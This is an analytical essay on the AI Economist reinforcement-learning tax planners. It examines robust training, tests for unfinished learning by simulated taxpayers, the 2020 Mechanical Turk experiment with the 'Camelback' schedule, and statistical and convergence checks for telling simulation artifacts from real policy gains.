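A small game shows how much a slightly irrational response can matter. Suppose the planner has a risky policy and a safe one. The risky policy pays the planner 100 if the taxpayer picks option L and 50 if the taxpayer picks option R, while the safe policy pays 99 either way. The taxpayer gets 100 from L and 99 from R under both policies. A perfectly rational taxpayer picks L, so the risky policy looks better by 1 point. But a taxpayer with a best-response gap of 1 point might pick R, and the risky policy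 then does worse by 49.

Several equilibria can also exist under the same policy, so even fully adapted taxpayers may not produce the score the planner saw in training. Zhao and colleagues therefore train the planner against taxpayers who try to hurt it, within limits. Each taxpayer maximizes

(λᵢ × uᵢ − u₀) / (1 + λᵢ)

where uᵢ is the taxpayer's own reward and u₀ is the planner's. When λᵢ is large, the taxpayer is almost entirely selfish. In the tax experiments λᵢ starts at 20, so the taxpayer puts 20 times as much weight on its own reward as on lowering the planner's. The program then adjusts λᵢ to keep the taxpayer's sacrifice near a set limit. It estimates the sacrifice by letting copies of the taxpayers train on their own rewards for a few rounds and recording how much they improve, which is a rough measure of the best-response gap.

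After training, Zhao and colleagues tested each planner on several types of taxpayers. Some had a different value of η, the constant that controls how quickly extra coins lose their appeal. Others had a stronger entropy bonus, which makes their actions more random. The planner's score was equality times productivity. The last row shows results for standard planners trained on the same type they were tested on.

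| Tax system | Original type (η = 0.23) | η = 0.11 | η = 0.19 | η = 0.27 | 10 times the entropy bonus | 100 times the entropy bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No taxes | 326 | 527 | 427 | 162 | 248 | 112 |
| US federal | 335 | 637 | 497 | 150 | 270 | 121 |
| Saez tax | 381 | 597 | 487 | 189 | 265 | 127 |
| Standard planner | 386 | 628 | 515 | 123 | 267 | 129 |
| Robust planner | 375 | 646 | 514 | 164 | 266 | 131 |
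| Standard planner trained on the tested type | 386 | 683 | 543 | 137 | 263 | 135 |

The standard planner did worst at η = 0.27, where it scored 123, compared with 162 for an economy without taxes. People with a higher η stop working sooner, so rates that suited the original taxpayers were too high for them. A planner trained with taxpayers who stopped learning early would face a similar problem once those taxpayers finished learning, because they too would react more strongly to taxes than they did in training.

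The last row gives direct evidence of unfinished learning, this time by the planner. A planner trained on taxpayers with η = 0.27 scored only 137 on them, although it could have matched the untaxed economy's 162 by setting every rate to zero. Either training stopped too early, or the entropy bonus kept the rates too random.

On the original taxpayers, the standard planner beat the Saez tax by about 1 percent, compared with 16 and 12 percent on the same score in the two versions of *The AI Economist*. Training ran for about 470 million steps, close to the length used in the 2020 version. The reason for the gap in results is unclear, but it suggests that the size of the planner's lead depends on details of training and evaluation.

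Zhao and colleagues trained nine planners with each method but averaged only the best three evaluation runs, because some runs did not stabilize. This hides how often each method fails. The instability also suggests that taxpayers sometimes keep changing their behavior even after the policy has stopped changing.

#### What the 15 percent refers to

Zhao and colleagues report that robust training improves welfare by 15 percent, but do not name the baseline. The figure matches a comparison with an economy without taxes, where welfare is 326, against 375 under the robust planner. Compared with the same economy, the Saez tax improves welfare by 17 percent and the standard planner by 18 percent, so welfare for the original taxpayers is about 3 percent lower under the robust planner than under the standard one.

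The robust planner helped mainly at η = 0.27, where it scored a third more than the standard planner. But Zhao and colleagues had used taxpayers with this same η to pick the robust planners from a larger set of candidates and to tune the limit on the taxpayers' sacrifice, so these taxpayers were not entirely new to the robust method. The Saez tax still scored higher at this η, with 189 against the robust planner's 164 ± 9. On the other unfamiliar types of taxpayer, the robust and standard planners scored within 3 percent of each other.

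Robust training is still a promising remedy for unfinished learning because it keeps the planner from relying on one exact response from taxpayers. But there is limited evidence that it helps in the tax economy, where the Saez tax and even the federal schedule were often about as reliable.

### Testing whether the taxpayers had finished

The most direct test is to freeze the finished planner and train new taxpayers from scratch under its policy. The new taxpayers should start without taxes and then face the frozen policy under a gradually rising tax cap, or they might learn to do nothing. If welfare after retraining matches its level at the end of joint training, the planner's score did not depend on the habits of one set of taxpayers. If welfare is lower, part of the gain was an artifact. The baselines need the same test, with equally long retraining and as many seeds.

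Another useful test is to keep training the old taxpayers under the frozen policy. If their utility rises while the planner's score falls, the planner was profiting from people who had not yet reacted. In the builder example with a 90 percent rate, the builder's utility rises from −80 to 1 during adaptation while revenue falls from 180 to 18.

Researchers can measure the gap by giving one taxpayer its own copy of the shared network and training only that copy while the tax policy and the other taxpayers stay fixed, then repeating this for each of the four taxpayers. The improvement is a lower bound on the true gap, because the copy may also miss the best response. The entropy bonus makes even well-trained taxpayers act somewhat randomly, which leaves a positive gap. Measuring the gap in the economy without taxes as well would show how much of it comes from the bonus.

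Doubling the training time tests whether both the taxpayers and the planner have finished learning. The planner's lead over the Saez tax was smaller in the later version of *The AI Economist*, which trained for longer. We would expect this if the planner had benefited from unfinished learning, but other settings also changed. A clean test would run the later version for two billion steps and change nothing else. In EconoJax, which is much faster, researchers could double the training time several times in an afternoon.

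## The 2020 experiment with human players

The 2020 version of *The AI Economist* also reports a test of a learned tax schedule with human players. Zheng and colleagues recruited US players through Amazon Mechanical Turk and had them play a simplified Gather-Trade-Build in groups of four. The planner had not trained with these players, so a schedule that relied on a habit of the simulated taxpayers could fail with them.

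### How a session worked

Each session took about half an hour and had four five-minute episodes, one each with no taxes, the US federal schedule, the Saez tax and the learned schedule. The order was random because players improve with practice. All players had already completed a qualification session that gave no information about taxes. They received $5 plus a bonus of up to $10, at 6 cents per unit of utility. Pay averaged $11.26, or roughly $20 an hour.

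Some rules stayed the same as in the simulation, and others changed to suit human players.

| Setting | Simulated taxpayers | Human players |
|---|---|---|
| Map | Four quadrants | The same |
| Players and skills | Four, with fixed skill levels | The same |
| Tax years | Ten, of 100 steps each | Ten, of 300 steps (30 seconds) each |
| End of the episode | Fixed, with no clock | Fixed, with a countdown on screen |
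| Trade | Open market | None |
| Actions that cost labor | Moving, gathering, trading, building | Building only, at 1.5 times the cost |
| Start of the top tax bracket | 510.3 coins | 170.1 coins |
| Learned tax | Can change every year | One fixed schedule |

Zheng and colleagues dropped trading because none of the trading screens they tried was usable enough. Because moving and gathering had no labor cost, they raised the labor cost of building to compensate.

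The screen also showed players how many more houses they could profitably build in the current tax year. This advice made results less variable, but taxes reduce output mainly by changing how many houses are worth building, and the software calculated that number for the players. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence about how people respond to taxes without help. An exit survey asked whether players had built more houses than recommended, but Zheng and colleagues do not report the answers.

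### Results

The learned schedule is called "Camelback" because of its shape. Its rates are higher than the baselines' on incomes between 39 and 160 coins in the original units. Zheng and colleagues ran two batches of sessions and reported a different score for each.

| | First batch | Second batch |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes played | 57 | 68 |
| Episodes excluded | 6 | 8 |
| Groups | Re-formed between episodes | Fixed for all four episodes |
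| Unit of the statistical test | Player | Group |
| Score | Equality times productivity | Income-weighted welfare |
| Camelback against no taxes | Significantly better | Significantly better |
| Camelback against US federal | Comparable | Significantly better |
| Camelback against Saez | Comparable | Significantly better |

The finding that the Camelback and the Saez tax performed comparably is weak because there were so few episodes. The 51 episodes remaining in the first batch amount to about 13 per tax system, and output varied widely between episodes. If the score's standard deviation between episodes was 30 percent of its average, two tax systems with 13 independent episodes each would have to differ by about 23 percent for the difference to be significant. Comparing the same players under both systems would lower this figure somewhat, but the Camelback could still have been 10 percent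 better or worse than the Saez tax without the experiment detecting it.

The first batch's test also treats each player as a separate observation, although all four players in an episode share the same equality and productivity. This makes the sample look larger than it is, so the lead over the free market is less certain than its statistical significance suggests. The second batch's test avoids this problem by comparing whole groups, but with four episodes per group, 68 episodes make only about 17 groups.

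The 2020 planner trains to maximize equality times productivity, but the Camelback's clear win was on welfare weighted by inverse income. If four players end with 100, 200, 300 and 400 coins, their weights are 48, 24, 16 and 12 percent, so the result depends heavily on the poorest player.

Zheng and colleagues observed that people used houses to block access to materials or trap others in corners, which the simulated taxpayers did not learn to do. The poorest player in these games may often have been one whom others had blocked or trapped. A trapped player still receives the rebate, so a schedule that collects more tax from middle incomes would protect that player better. This could explain the Camelback's win, but the published results don't show how much the trapped players received.

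Zheng and colleagues could settle part of the uncertainty by publishing both scores for both batches. If the Camelback also had the highest income-weighted welfare in the first batch, the result would be much stronger.

#### The excluded episodes

Zheng and colleagues dropped every episode in which the four players together produced fewer than 1,000 coins. They used low output as a sign of severe lag, disconnections or players who did not move, all of which they had seen in some episodes. The rule removed 14 of 125 episodes, or about 11 percent.

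This rule is a problem because taxes affect output. If a tax discourages people from working, more of its episodes fall below 1,000 coins, and the rule removes that tax's worst results. Suppose 13 of 15 episodes under some tax produce 1,500 coins each and two produce 800 because players gave up. The true average is about 1,407 coins, but the average after exclusion is 1,500, nearly 7 percent higher.

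The rule could have favored any of the four tax systems, depending on how many of the 14 excluded episodes came from each, which Zheng and colleagues do not report. A safer rule would exclude episodes based on connection logs or movement, regardless of output. Reporting the results for all 125 episodes would also show whether the exclusions changed the findings.

### How the Camelback was chosen

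Zheng and colleagues picked the Camelback from schedules produced by planners trained with a low entropy bonus, the reward for keeping tax rates random. They considered only schedules that performed at least as well as the baselines. In simulation, the Camelback was competitive with the Saez tax on both scores. The 16 percent lead over the Saez tax came from a different planner, so the experiment did not test whether that lead carries over to people.

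Zheng and colleagues preferred low-entropy planners because high-entropy ones transferred less well to the new setting, though they give no figures for the difference. A high entropy bonus keeps the tax rates noisy, especially in nearly empty brackets. This noise may do little harm to the scores of simulated taxpayers, who practice under such rates for hundreds of millions of steps, but a person who has just read a two-minute tutorial has no such practice. The worse transfer suggests that part of what a high-entropy planner learns is noise that only its own simulated taxpayers can cope with.

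Choosing the schedule this way may also have biased the results. If researchers try five equally good schedules once each in a noisy test, the best-looking one will on average score about 1.2 standard errors above its true value. Testing the winner on new data removes this bias. *The AI Economist* does not specify how many candidates there were, or whether the high-entropy planners failed with people or only in simulations. If the choice relied only on simulations, or on earlier sessions outside the two batches, the published comparison is free of this bias.

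The Camelback's shape was probably not an accident of one training run. In the 2022 version of *The AI Economist*, which averages ten runs in the four-taxpayer economy, the highest rates again fall on incomes between 39 and 160 coins. Those runs used the same bracket cutoffs and a similar map with four quadrants, so the shape could still depend on either.

Zheng and colleagues also took the Saez tax's average rates from the simulation and applied them to people unchanged. An economist applying the Saez formula would have measured how much these players earned and how strongly they reacted to taxes, then recalculated the rates. In the second batch, the Camelback therefore beat a Saez tax designed for simulated taxpayers who could trade.

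### What the experiment could have exposed

The experiment could not reveal a tax increase aimed at the last year, because the Camelback has the same rates in all ten years. Such an increase would also have gained little in this experiment, because gathering required no labor. The countdown made the end of the episode more obvious to people than to the simulated taxpayers, so any rush to use up materials would have remained.

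People produced less than the simulated taxpayers, and the old bracket cutoffs would have left the upper brackets mostly empty. Zheng and colleagues therefore divided the cutoffs by three, so that each bracket held roughly the same share of incomes as before. This was fair, since all the tax systems used the same cutoffs, but it spared the schedule the harder test of a different income distribution. If few simulated incomes had reached the top bracket, few human incomes would have reached it either, and the experiment would have done little to test the top rate.

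The smaller brackets also made the schedule coarser relative to the income from one house. The fifth bracket shrank from 43 coins wide to 14. If the best builder still earned 22.2 coins per house, as the unchanged skill levels suggest, one house brought in more than the bracket's full width, so that player could hardly respond to the bracket's rate separately from the rates on either side.

The experiment again had four players, so each person still got back a quarter of their own tax. The four skill levels were also the same, so a schedule fitted to the gaps between four particular incomes had a good chance of still fitting. Human incomes were less predictable, however. Zheng and colleagues note that earnings depend on a player's strategy as well as their preset skill. A schedule that relied on exact incomes might therefore have done worse with people, which made the experiment a mild test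 for such schedules.

The experiment also used the same map, so it provides no evidence about other maps. Removing trade changed how the map affected players, since a player who started far from wood could no longer buy it. The Camelback held up under this change, which is some evidence that it does not depend on one exact set of rules.

The experiment also had no market, so one explanation for the planner's lead in simulation remains untested with people. Zheng and colleagues had traced part of that lead to trade with a single large buyer of materials. Under the Saez tax, the best builder gathered more materials personally and bought fewer from the others, which reduced both output and the sellers' income. The learned tax kept the builder buying materials from the others.

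The experiment was most useful for detecting schedules that scored well only because the simulated taxpayers hadn't yet learned to avoid them, since human players could react in their own way. But each group played the Camelback for only five minutes. People who haven't yet worked out how to respond to a tax can make it look better than it is, just as half-trained neural networks can. Random ordering doesn't correct for this, because it balances general practice but gives nobody long experience of one tax. The on-screen advice reduced the problem within each tax year, but it did not show players how to save tax by shifting income between years. Zheng and colleagues do not report whether players tried to do so.

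### The case for encouragement, and later tests

Zheng and colleagues consider the results encouraging because the planner needed no economic theory or estimate of how strongly people respond to taxes, and because its rates worked without retraining on human data. In an accompanying Salesforce post, *The AI Economist*, they call the transfer "surprising and encouraging" and say the Camelback ranked similarly against the baselines with people and with simulated taxpayers. This claim is fair for the Camelback, which was roughly level with the Saez tax in both settings. The success is modest but real because a schedule learned entirely in simulation did no worse than established alternatives with people and rules that were not part of its training.

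The paper lists among its limits that people and simulated taxpayers behave differently, that players keep improving with practice, and that a preset payoff per house only partly captures skill. The simulation is also small and leaves out social motives such as concern for others. The paper does not endorse the Camelback for a real economy, and it suggests further experiments with people on how to use taxes that change from year to year.

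No one appears to have published a replication with people. The main text of the 2022 version omits the experiment and covers only rational behavior. The tax experiment in *Social World Model-Augmented Mechanism Design Policy Learning* also uses simulated taxpayers trained by reinforcement learning.

Researchers at Google DeepMind have tested other learned planners with people, in games without taxes or building. In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022), players decided how much of their money to share with the group, and a planner learned to return the shared money in a way that players would vote for.

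*Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) describes a later game whose methods are closer to those of the tax experiment. Four players draw on a common pool. Each round, the planner hands out part of the pool, the players decide how much to give back, and whatever they return grows by 40 percent. The planner trained on neural networks that imitated recorded human play. In games with 40 new groups of people, players earned about 150 percent more under this planner than under the best of three simple rules, and their incomes were less unequal.

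Several features of this work would improve a repeat of the tax experiment:

- Players did not know when the game would end. In the last experiment, each game ran for at least 25 rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of stopping after every further round.
- Koster and colleagues excluded only games in which a player dropped out, about 10 percent of them, and applied no threshold for output. Players may still be more likely to quit under a planner that gives them nothing, so this rule is not perfect.
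- Statistical tests compared whole groups, with 40 to 80 groups per planner in the main experiments.
- In the last experiment, the same groups played three games in a row. Income rose from the first game to the third under the learned planner but fell under the simple rule, so a single game would have understated the difference.

*Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025) describes a paradox in training planners on imitations of people. Researchers need a good model of people to train a planner, but they can only record how people respond to a planner that already exists. One solution is to record people under one planner, train imitators on the data, train a new planner on the imitators, test it on new people, and repeat. In the sharing game, about seven rounds produced a planner more popular than strong rules designed by humans. For taxes, the recorded play from the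 125 Camelback-era episodes could have supplied the data for the first round.

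## A procedure for telling artifacts from policy insight

A research team can run most checks for artifacts with the simulator alone, without the time and expense of experiments with people. Reading the logs of a finished run takes almost no time or compute, while retraining a planner and its taxpayers under new settings can take more than the original study. The team should start with the least demanding checks, because they often show which of the others are worth running. Before running any of them, it has to decide which settings to vary.

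### Which settings belong to the question

Some of the suspect settings have real counterparts. Elections end a government's term on a known date, tax statutes use brackets, and some communities have only a few households. One could therefore argue that a planner that adapts to such features has learned something true.

Galán and colleagues distinguish core assumptions, which the modeler believes matter for the purpose of the model, from accessory assumptions, which are there only because the program can't run without them. An artifact appears when an accessory assumption causes an important result and the modeler believes that it doesn't. In their example, a result holds on a grid of square cells and disappears on a grid of hexagons. The same assumption can be core in one study and accessory in another, depending on what the team wants to claim.

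How researchers calibrate a simulation often shows what they want to claim. Zheng and colleagues matched theirs to US incomes, so their four taxpayers represent a nation, and the number four is incidental to the claim.

The team should also ask whether real people face the setting in the same way as simulated ones. In Gather-Trade-Build, the episode ends for everyone at step 1,000. An election ends a government's term, but taxpayers keep their savings and materials, and the next government inherits the consequences. To study elections, researchers could stop the planner's reward at step 1,000 and let the taxpayers continue under a successor. A late tax increase in that simulation would be evidence about governments with short terms, which economists have studied at least since William Nordhaus's *The Political Business Cycle* (1975).

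If the question is how to revise the US federal tax schedule, the brackets are part of it because the actual schedule has them. The planner's 5-point rate steps are accessory, since only two of the seven federal rates are multiples of 5. If the question is how marginal rates should vary with income in general, the brackets are accessory too.

A team should write these decisions down before it runs anything, because once it has results it may be inclined to call a setting realistic just because the gain depends on it. Where a decision is doubtful, the team can run the simulation both ways. If the gain is the same, the team doesn't need to resolve the doubt.

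### Four steps, cheapest first

| Step | Planner | Taxpayers | Question | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect the policy | Finished | Finished | Does the policy contain suspicious patterns? | None |
| Re-evaluate | Frozen | Frozen | Does the finished system still work under the new setting? | None |
| Retrain taxpayers | Frozen | Learn again | Is the tax schedule still good once people have adapted? | Part of a full run |
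| Retrain both | Learns again | Learn again | Does the method still find a gain, and with which schedule? | Full runs, including the baselines |

Inspection means breaking the learned rates down by tax year and bracket, alongside the incomes and revenue behind each rate. A jump in year ten suggests an effect of the fixed horizon, and a rate that varies at random from year to year suggests that the bracket is nearly empty. Inspection can't show how much either pattern contributes to welfare, but it helps a team decide what to test next.

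This is also the time to look for programming errors, which can look just like artifacts. Galán and colleagues define an error as a mismatch between what developers think the model is and what it actually is. In Gather-Trade-Build, only building creates coins, so one quick check is whether the taxpayers' holdings at the end of every episode equal the total payments for the houses they built.

Re-evaluation runs the trained planner and taxpayers under a changed setting with learning switched off. Four hundred episodes take 400,000 steps, or 0.04 percent of the billion steps in Zheng and colleagues' training runs. Re-evaluation suits small changes to which the taxpayers have already learned to respond, such as replacing the year-ten tax rates with the average of the other nine years' rates.

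Re-evaluating after a larger change, such as a new map, gives ambiguous results. Welfare can collapse because the taxpayers don't know the map, or stay high because they haven't yet learned to avoid the tax under the new conditions. Retraining the taxpayers under the frozen tax schedule resolves both problems.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a planner leads the Saez tax by 12 percent on the map it was trained on. On a new map, it trails by 20 percent with both the planner and the taxpayers frozen, leads by 9 percent after the taxpayers retrain, and leads by 11 percent after both retrain. In this case, the drop came from the taxpayers, who had learned behavior specific to the old map. The tax schedule carried over well, since retraining the planner too added only about 2 points.

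Retraining both the planner and the taxpayers takes the most compute of any step, and its result is easy to misread because the new planner can exploit the new setting just as the old planner exploited the old one. If the episode is lengthened, for example, the new planner can move a last-year tax increase to the new last year, and its lead may look stable. Retraining only the taxpayers, with the old schedule frozen, would expose the dependence on the end date.

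Ten runs each for the planner and the Saez tax at horizons of 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 steps, with a million episodes per run, would take 140 billion steps in total. The original four-taxpayer comparison took about 40 billion for one welfare score. The search for the Saez tax's best elasticity also has to be repeated at every horizon, or the planner's lead could grow only because the baseline was tuned for a different horizon. Rawat notes that small implementation choices can determine whether a reinforcement learning algorithm converges, so a lower score after retraining may only mean that the old training settings no longer work well.

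When taxpayers retrain for every candidate policy, computing time depends largely on the number of candidates, which a different kind of planner could reduce. In the apple-picking task Harvest, Gasztowtt and colleagues had a language model propose each new policy after reading a description of the task and the results so far. This planner converged after about 12 policies, compared with about 980 for the AI Economist's method, and scored at least as well (46.4 against 44.7). In Clean Up it needed about 30 policies instead of 820 but scored only 35.6, against 43.9. Such a planner might be good enough to explore many settings before a team devotes its computing time to a few of them.

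### Refinement tests

Engineers who simulate airflow have a similar problem. They divide space into a grid, and their results depend on the size of the grid cells, which has no counterpart in real air. To check for this, they repeat the simulation on finer and finer grids and see whether the result settles. Patrick Roache's *Perspective* (1994) proposed the grid convergence index as a uniform way to report these tests. The NPARC Alliance's *Examining Spatial (Grid) Convergence*, a tutorial on a NASA website, explains the method.

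Let f₁ be the result on the finest grid and f₂ and f₃ the results on two coarser ones, with cells r times wider each time. The method assumes that the error is proportional to the cell width raised to some power p, which engineers call the order of convergence. Three results are enough to estimate p and the value f₀ that the simulation would reach with infinitely small cells:

p = ln[(f₃ − f₂) / (f₂ − f₁)] / ln r

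f₀ = f₁ + (f₁ − f₂) / (r^p − 1)

The grid convergence index gives an error band around the finest result, as a fraction of that result:

index = F × |(f₂ − f₁) / f₁| / (r^p − 1)

F is a safety factor, which the NPARC Alliance sets at 1.25 for three or more grids and 3 for two. Dividing by r^p − 1 makes tests with different step sizes comparable. Without it, researchers could make the change between two results look as small as they liked by barely refining the grid.

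The NPARC Alliance applies the method to the pressure recovery of an engine inlet. Halving the grid spacing twice gives values of 0.96178, 0.96854 and 0.97050. The order of convergence is 1.79, close to the theoretical value of 2. The extrapolated pressure recovery is 0.97130, and the grid convergence index is 0.1 percent.

#### An invented example for a tax planner

The same arithmetic works for episode length if 1 divided by the horizon replaces the cell width. The leads in this table are invented.

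| Horizon (steps) | Planner's lead over the Saez tax | Change from the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 12% | |
| 2,000 | 7% | −5 points |
| 4,000 | 6% | −1 point |

The second change is one-fifth of the first, so r^p is 5 and p is about 2.3. If the pattern continues, the next doublings will lower the lead by 0.2 points, then 0.04, and so on, for a total of 0.25, and the lead will settle at about 5.75 percent. The index is 1.25 × (1/6) / 4, or 5.2 percent of the 6 percent lead, which is a band of about 0.3 points on either side. Roughly half of the original 12 percent lead would have depended on the short horizon.

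Three results aren't enough to check the pattern fitted to them, however. The NPARC Alliance recommends checking that the grids are fine enough by dividing the index for the two coarser grids by r^p times the index for the two finer ones. The ratio should be close to 1, and in the inlet example it is 1.002. But when p is calculated from the same three results, the ratio always equals f₁/f₂, which here is 0.97050/0.96854, or 1.002. Checking the pattern requires a fourth run. In the invented example, a run with a horizon of 8,000 steps should give a lead of 5.8 percent if the pattern holds.

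Designers of airflow software know from theory roughly what p should be, but nobody has such a theory for learned planners, and the choice of p matters. If a tax increase in the last year brings in about the same amount however long the episode is, its share of total welfare should shrink in inverse proportion to the horizon, which means p = 1. With p = 1, the last two results extrapolate to 5 percent and the first two to 2 percent. These disagree, so a one-time gain in the last year can't be the whole explanation for the invented numbers.

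#### When not to extrapolate

Noisy training is the most common reason not to extrapolate. Suppose each lead has a standard error of 0.9 points, as it would with ten runs per tax system and welfare that varied by 2 percent between runs. Leads of 12, 7.9 and 5.1 percent are then about as plausible as 12, 7 and 6, but they extrapolate to −0.9 percent. If the last two leads were 6.1 and 6.9, the changes between successive leads would have opposite signs and the formula for p would have no solution. With this much noise, a team should report the three leads with their uncertainty and leave out the limit.

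Extrapolation also requires a smooth response. The NPARC Alliance warns that the method is invalid near shock waves, where the flow changes abruptly. Taxpayers' behavior can change abruptly too, for example when a longer episode makes it worthwhile for a gatherer to become a builder.

Every run in a refinement test must also have converged. In a tax simulation, this means the taxpayers must have finished learning at each horizon. Otherwise a trend across horizons could arise because longer episodes are harder to learn, so the test for convergence should come first.

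A simulation can converge cleanly to the wrong answer. The NPARC Alliance distinguishes the value that a simulation approaches from the true physical answer. In Gather-Trade-Build, coins only accumulate, so as episodes lengthen indefinitely, the population becomes very rich and hardly wants to build. Researchers could make the long-episode limit meaningful by having taxpayers spend coins on living costs.

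### How many runs

In *The AI Economist*, Zheng and colleagues compare tax systems with a two-sample t-test on five or ten runs of each. They rightly count each run as one observation, because the 3,000 episodes behind a run's score cover only the last 0.3 percent of training and come from nearly the same networks, so they are not independent.

Five observations are very few. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) reports an experiment in which a simulated robot was trained ten times with the same algorithm and settings, changing only the seed. When the runs were split into two groups of five, the groups' average learning curves differed significantly by chance alone (p = 0.0016). The paper also warns against reporting only the best few runs, and Zhao and colleagues scored their robust tax planners that way.

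The number of runs determines how small a difference a study can reliably detect. The table shows the smallest difference that a two-sample t-test at the 5 percent level detects in 80 percent of cases. The last column assumes that welfare has a standard deviation of 2 percent between runs.

| Runs per tax system | Detectable difference, in standard deviations | Detectable difference in welfare |
|---|---|---|
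| 5 | 2.0 | 4.0% |
| 10 | 1.3 | 2.6% |
| 20 | 0.9 | 1.8% |
| 64 | 0.5 | 1.0% |

Ten runs are therefore enough to establish a 12 percent lead over the Saez tax but may miss a 2 percent lead. These figures assume normally distributed scores with equal variance. *How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) shows that departures from the usual assumptions can make the calculated error rates inaccurate. Their *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) compares the available tests by how often they raise false alarms and miss real differences. A team could run a small pilot study to estimate the variation between its own runs, then use that estimate to choose the number of runs.

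Testing for an artifact takes more runs than testing for a lead, because it requires measuring how much the lead changes between two settings. That comparison involves four averages, each with its own error. With ten runs per average and the same 2 percent variation, the change in the lead has a 95 percent confidence interval of about 2.5 points either way. Narrowing it to 1 point either way takes about 62 runs per average, or roughly 250 in total. With fewer runs, a team can still detect the collapse of a large gain.

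Skipping this comparison and noting only that the lead is significant under one setting and insignificant under another is a mistake, because a lead of 3 percent that just passes the test and a lead of 2 percent that just fails it are practically the same result. Testing many settings also produces false alarms. With 15 independent tests at the 5 percent level, the chance that at least one is significant is 54 percent even if none of the settings matters, so a team should name its main comparisons in advance or use a stricter threshold.

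#### More seeds or more settings

Running more seeds in one economy reduces the uncertainty about that economy but not about others. Suppose a planner's lead over the Saez tax varies from map to map with a standard deviation of 4 points, and the team has enough computing time for 50 runs of each tax system. If it uses all of them on one map, the estimated lead has a standard error of 0.4 points for that map, but about 4 points as an estimate of the average lead across maps. Two runs per tax system on each of 25 maps would take the same computing time and reduce the standard error of the average to 0.9 points.

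This works for maps because a generator can draw them at random from the same distribution. Horizons and populations have an order, and the team wants to know the trend, so a few widely spaced values with many seeds each are more useful than many values with one or two seeds each.

### A market that had not settled

Economists who build agent-based models face the same questions about run length and the number of runs. *Automated and Distributed Statistical Analysis of Economic Agent-Based Models* (Vandin, Giachini and colleagues, 2021) presents software that answers them automatically. The paper distinguishes questions about a set period after a given start, such as the unemployment rate in each of the first 400 quarters, from questions about the steady state, which is the long-run behavior after the influence of the starting conditions has worn off. For steady-state questions, researchers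 must discard the early part of each run, called the warm-up, and guessing its length can cause serious errors.

Their main example is a betting market that Kets and colleagues simulated in 2014. Three bettors wager repeatedly on an event that happens with a constant probability. They hold fixed beliefs that this probability is 30, 50 and 80 percent, respectively. Each bets cautiously, giving 1 percent weight to their own belief and 99 percent to the current market price. Kets and colleagues ran the market 1,000 times for 100,000 steps and averaged the last 10,000. They concluded that all three bettors can keep some wealth in the long run, and that the price matches the true probability.

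Both conclusions were wrong. In 2019, Giulio Bottazzi and Daniele Giachini proved that at most two of the bettors keep any wealth. Vandin and colleagues traced the discrepancy to the bettors' caution, which makes wealth move so slowly that the warm-up lasts more than 4 million steps. The table shows the average long-run shares of wealth when the true probability is 60 percent.

| Bettor's belief | After discarding 90,000 steps | After the full warm-up |
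|---|---|---|
| 30% | 8.9% | 0% |
| 50% | 51.9% | 66.8% |
| 80% | 39.2% | 33.2% |

The mistake about the price arose because Kets and colleagues used the range of the middle 90 percent of their 1,000 run averages as a confidence interval. This range shows how much single runs differ, so it doesn't shrink with more runs. The uncertainty of the overall average is about 32 times smaller (the square root of 1,000). With correct intervals, the price differs slightly from the true probability in most cases.

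Vandin and colleagues' software finds the end of the warm-up by dividing one long run into 128 consecutive blocks and averaging each block. It ignores the first four blocks, then tests whether the other averages look like independent draws from the same normal distribution. If they don't, it doubles the length of the blocks and tries again.

A tax team could apply this test to the planner's lead during training, treating the learning period as the warm-up. This would be stricter than judging from a chart whether the curve has flattened. Passing the test would show only that the lead has stopped drifting. Gather-Trade-Build has no steady state within an episode because wealth keeps growing.

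The software also compares the average of one long run with the average of many short ones. In a variant of the betting market with two bettors, the long run averaged 0.498 and the short runs 0.426. They differ because the price ends up near either 0.2 or 0.5, depending on early luck, so no market settles at the average of 0.426. Training can split in the same way. If half the planners learn rising rates and the other half learn falling ones, the average schedule is flat even though no planner learned a flat one. Plotting each seed's schedule separately would reveal this.

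Studies in this field often use too few runs. Vandin and colleagues cite a review by Davide Secchi and Raffaello Seri, who found that most of 55 agent-based models in management journals lacked acceptable statistical power, mainly for this reason. Vandin and colleagues also tested a large macroeconomic model that its developers had run 100 times. They needed up to 378 runs to reach the precision they wanted in the most volatile periods.

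### What each outcome allows a team to claim

| Result when an accessory setting changes | Justified claim | Claim that needs more evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The gain vanishes | The original gain was an artifact of that setting | Learned planners have no advantage in any economy |
| The gain settles at a smaller value | The smaller value is the gain in this economy, and the rest was an artifact | The remaining gain is a policy insight |
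| The gain stays but the schedule changes | Training a planner finds good taxes in economies of this kind | Any particular rate is good policy |
| The gain and the schedule both stay | The schedule doesn't depend on the settings tested | The schedule would work in a real country |
| The gain keeps changing | The gain has a known size only at the settings tested | The gain has a stable size |

A lead counts as having vanished only if the confidence interval excludes any gain large enough to matter. With only five seeds, a lead that is no longer statistically significant could still be 3 percent.

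The remaining gain in the second row still needs an economic explanation that the team can test. For example, if a planner supposedly wins by keeping the best builder in the market for wood, its lead should disappear when the team switches off trade and retrains the planner and the agents.

The third row is the hardest to interpret because schedules can change for harmless reasons. For example, rates can shift in brackets that hardly anyone reaches. Swapping the schedules between settings and retraining the taxpayers, as in the test across maps, shows whether the differences matter. If the schedules do equally well in both settings, the team should publish the range of rates that work about equally well. If each does well only under its own setting, the best tax depends on that setting, which suggests an artifact when the setting is the number of steps in an episode.
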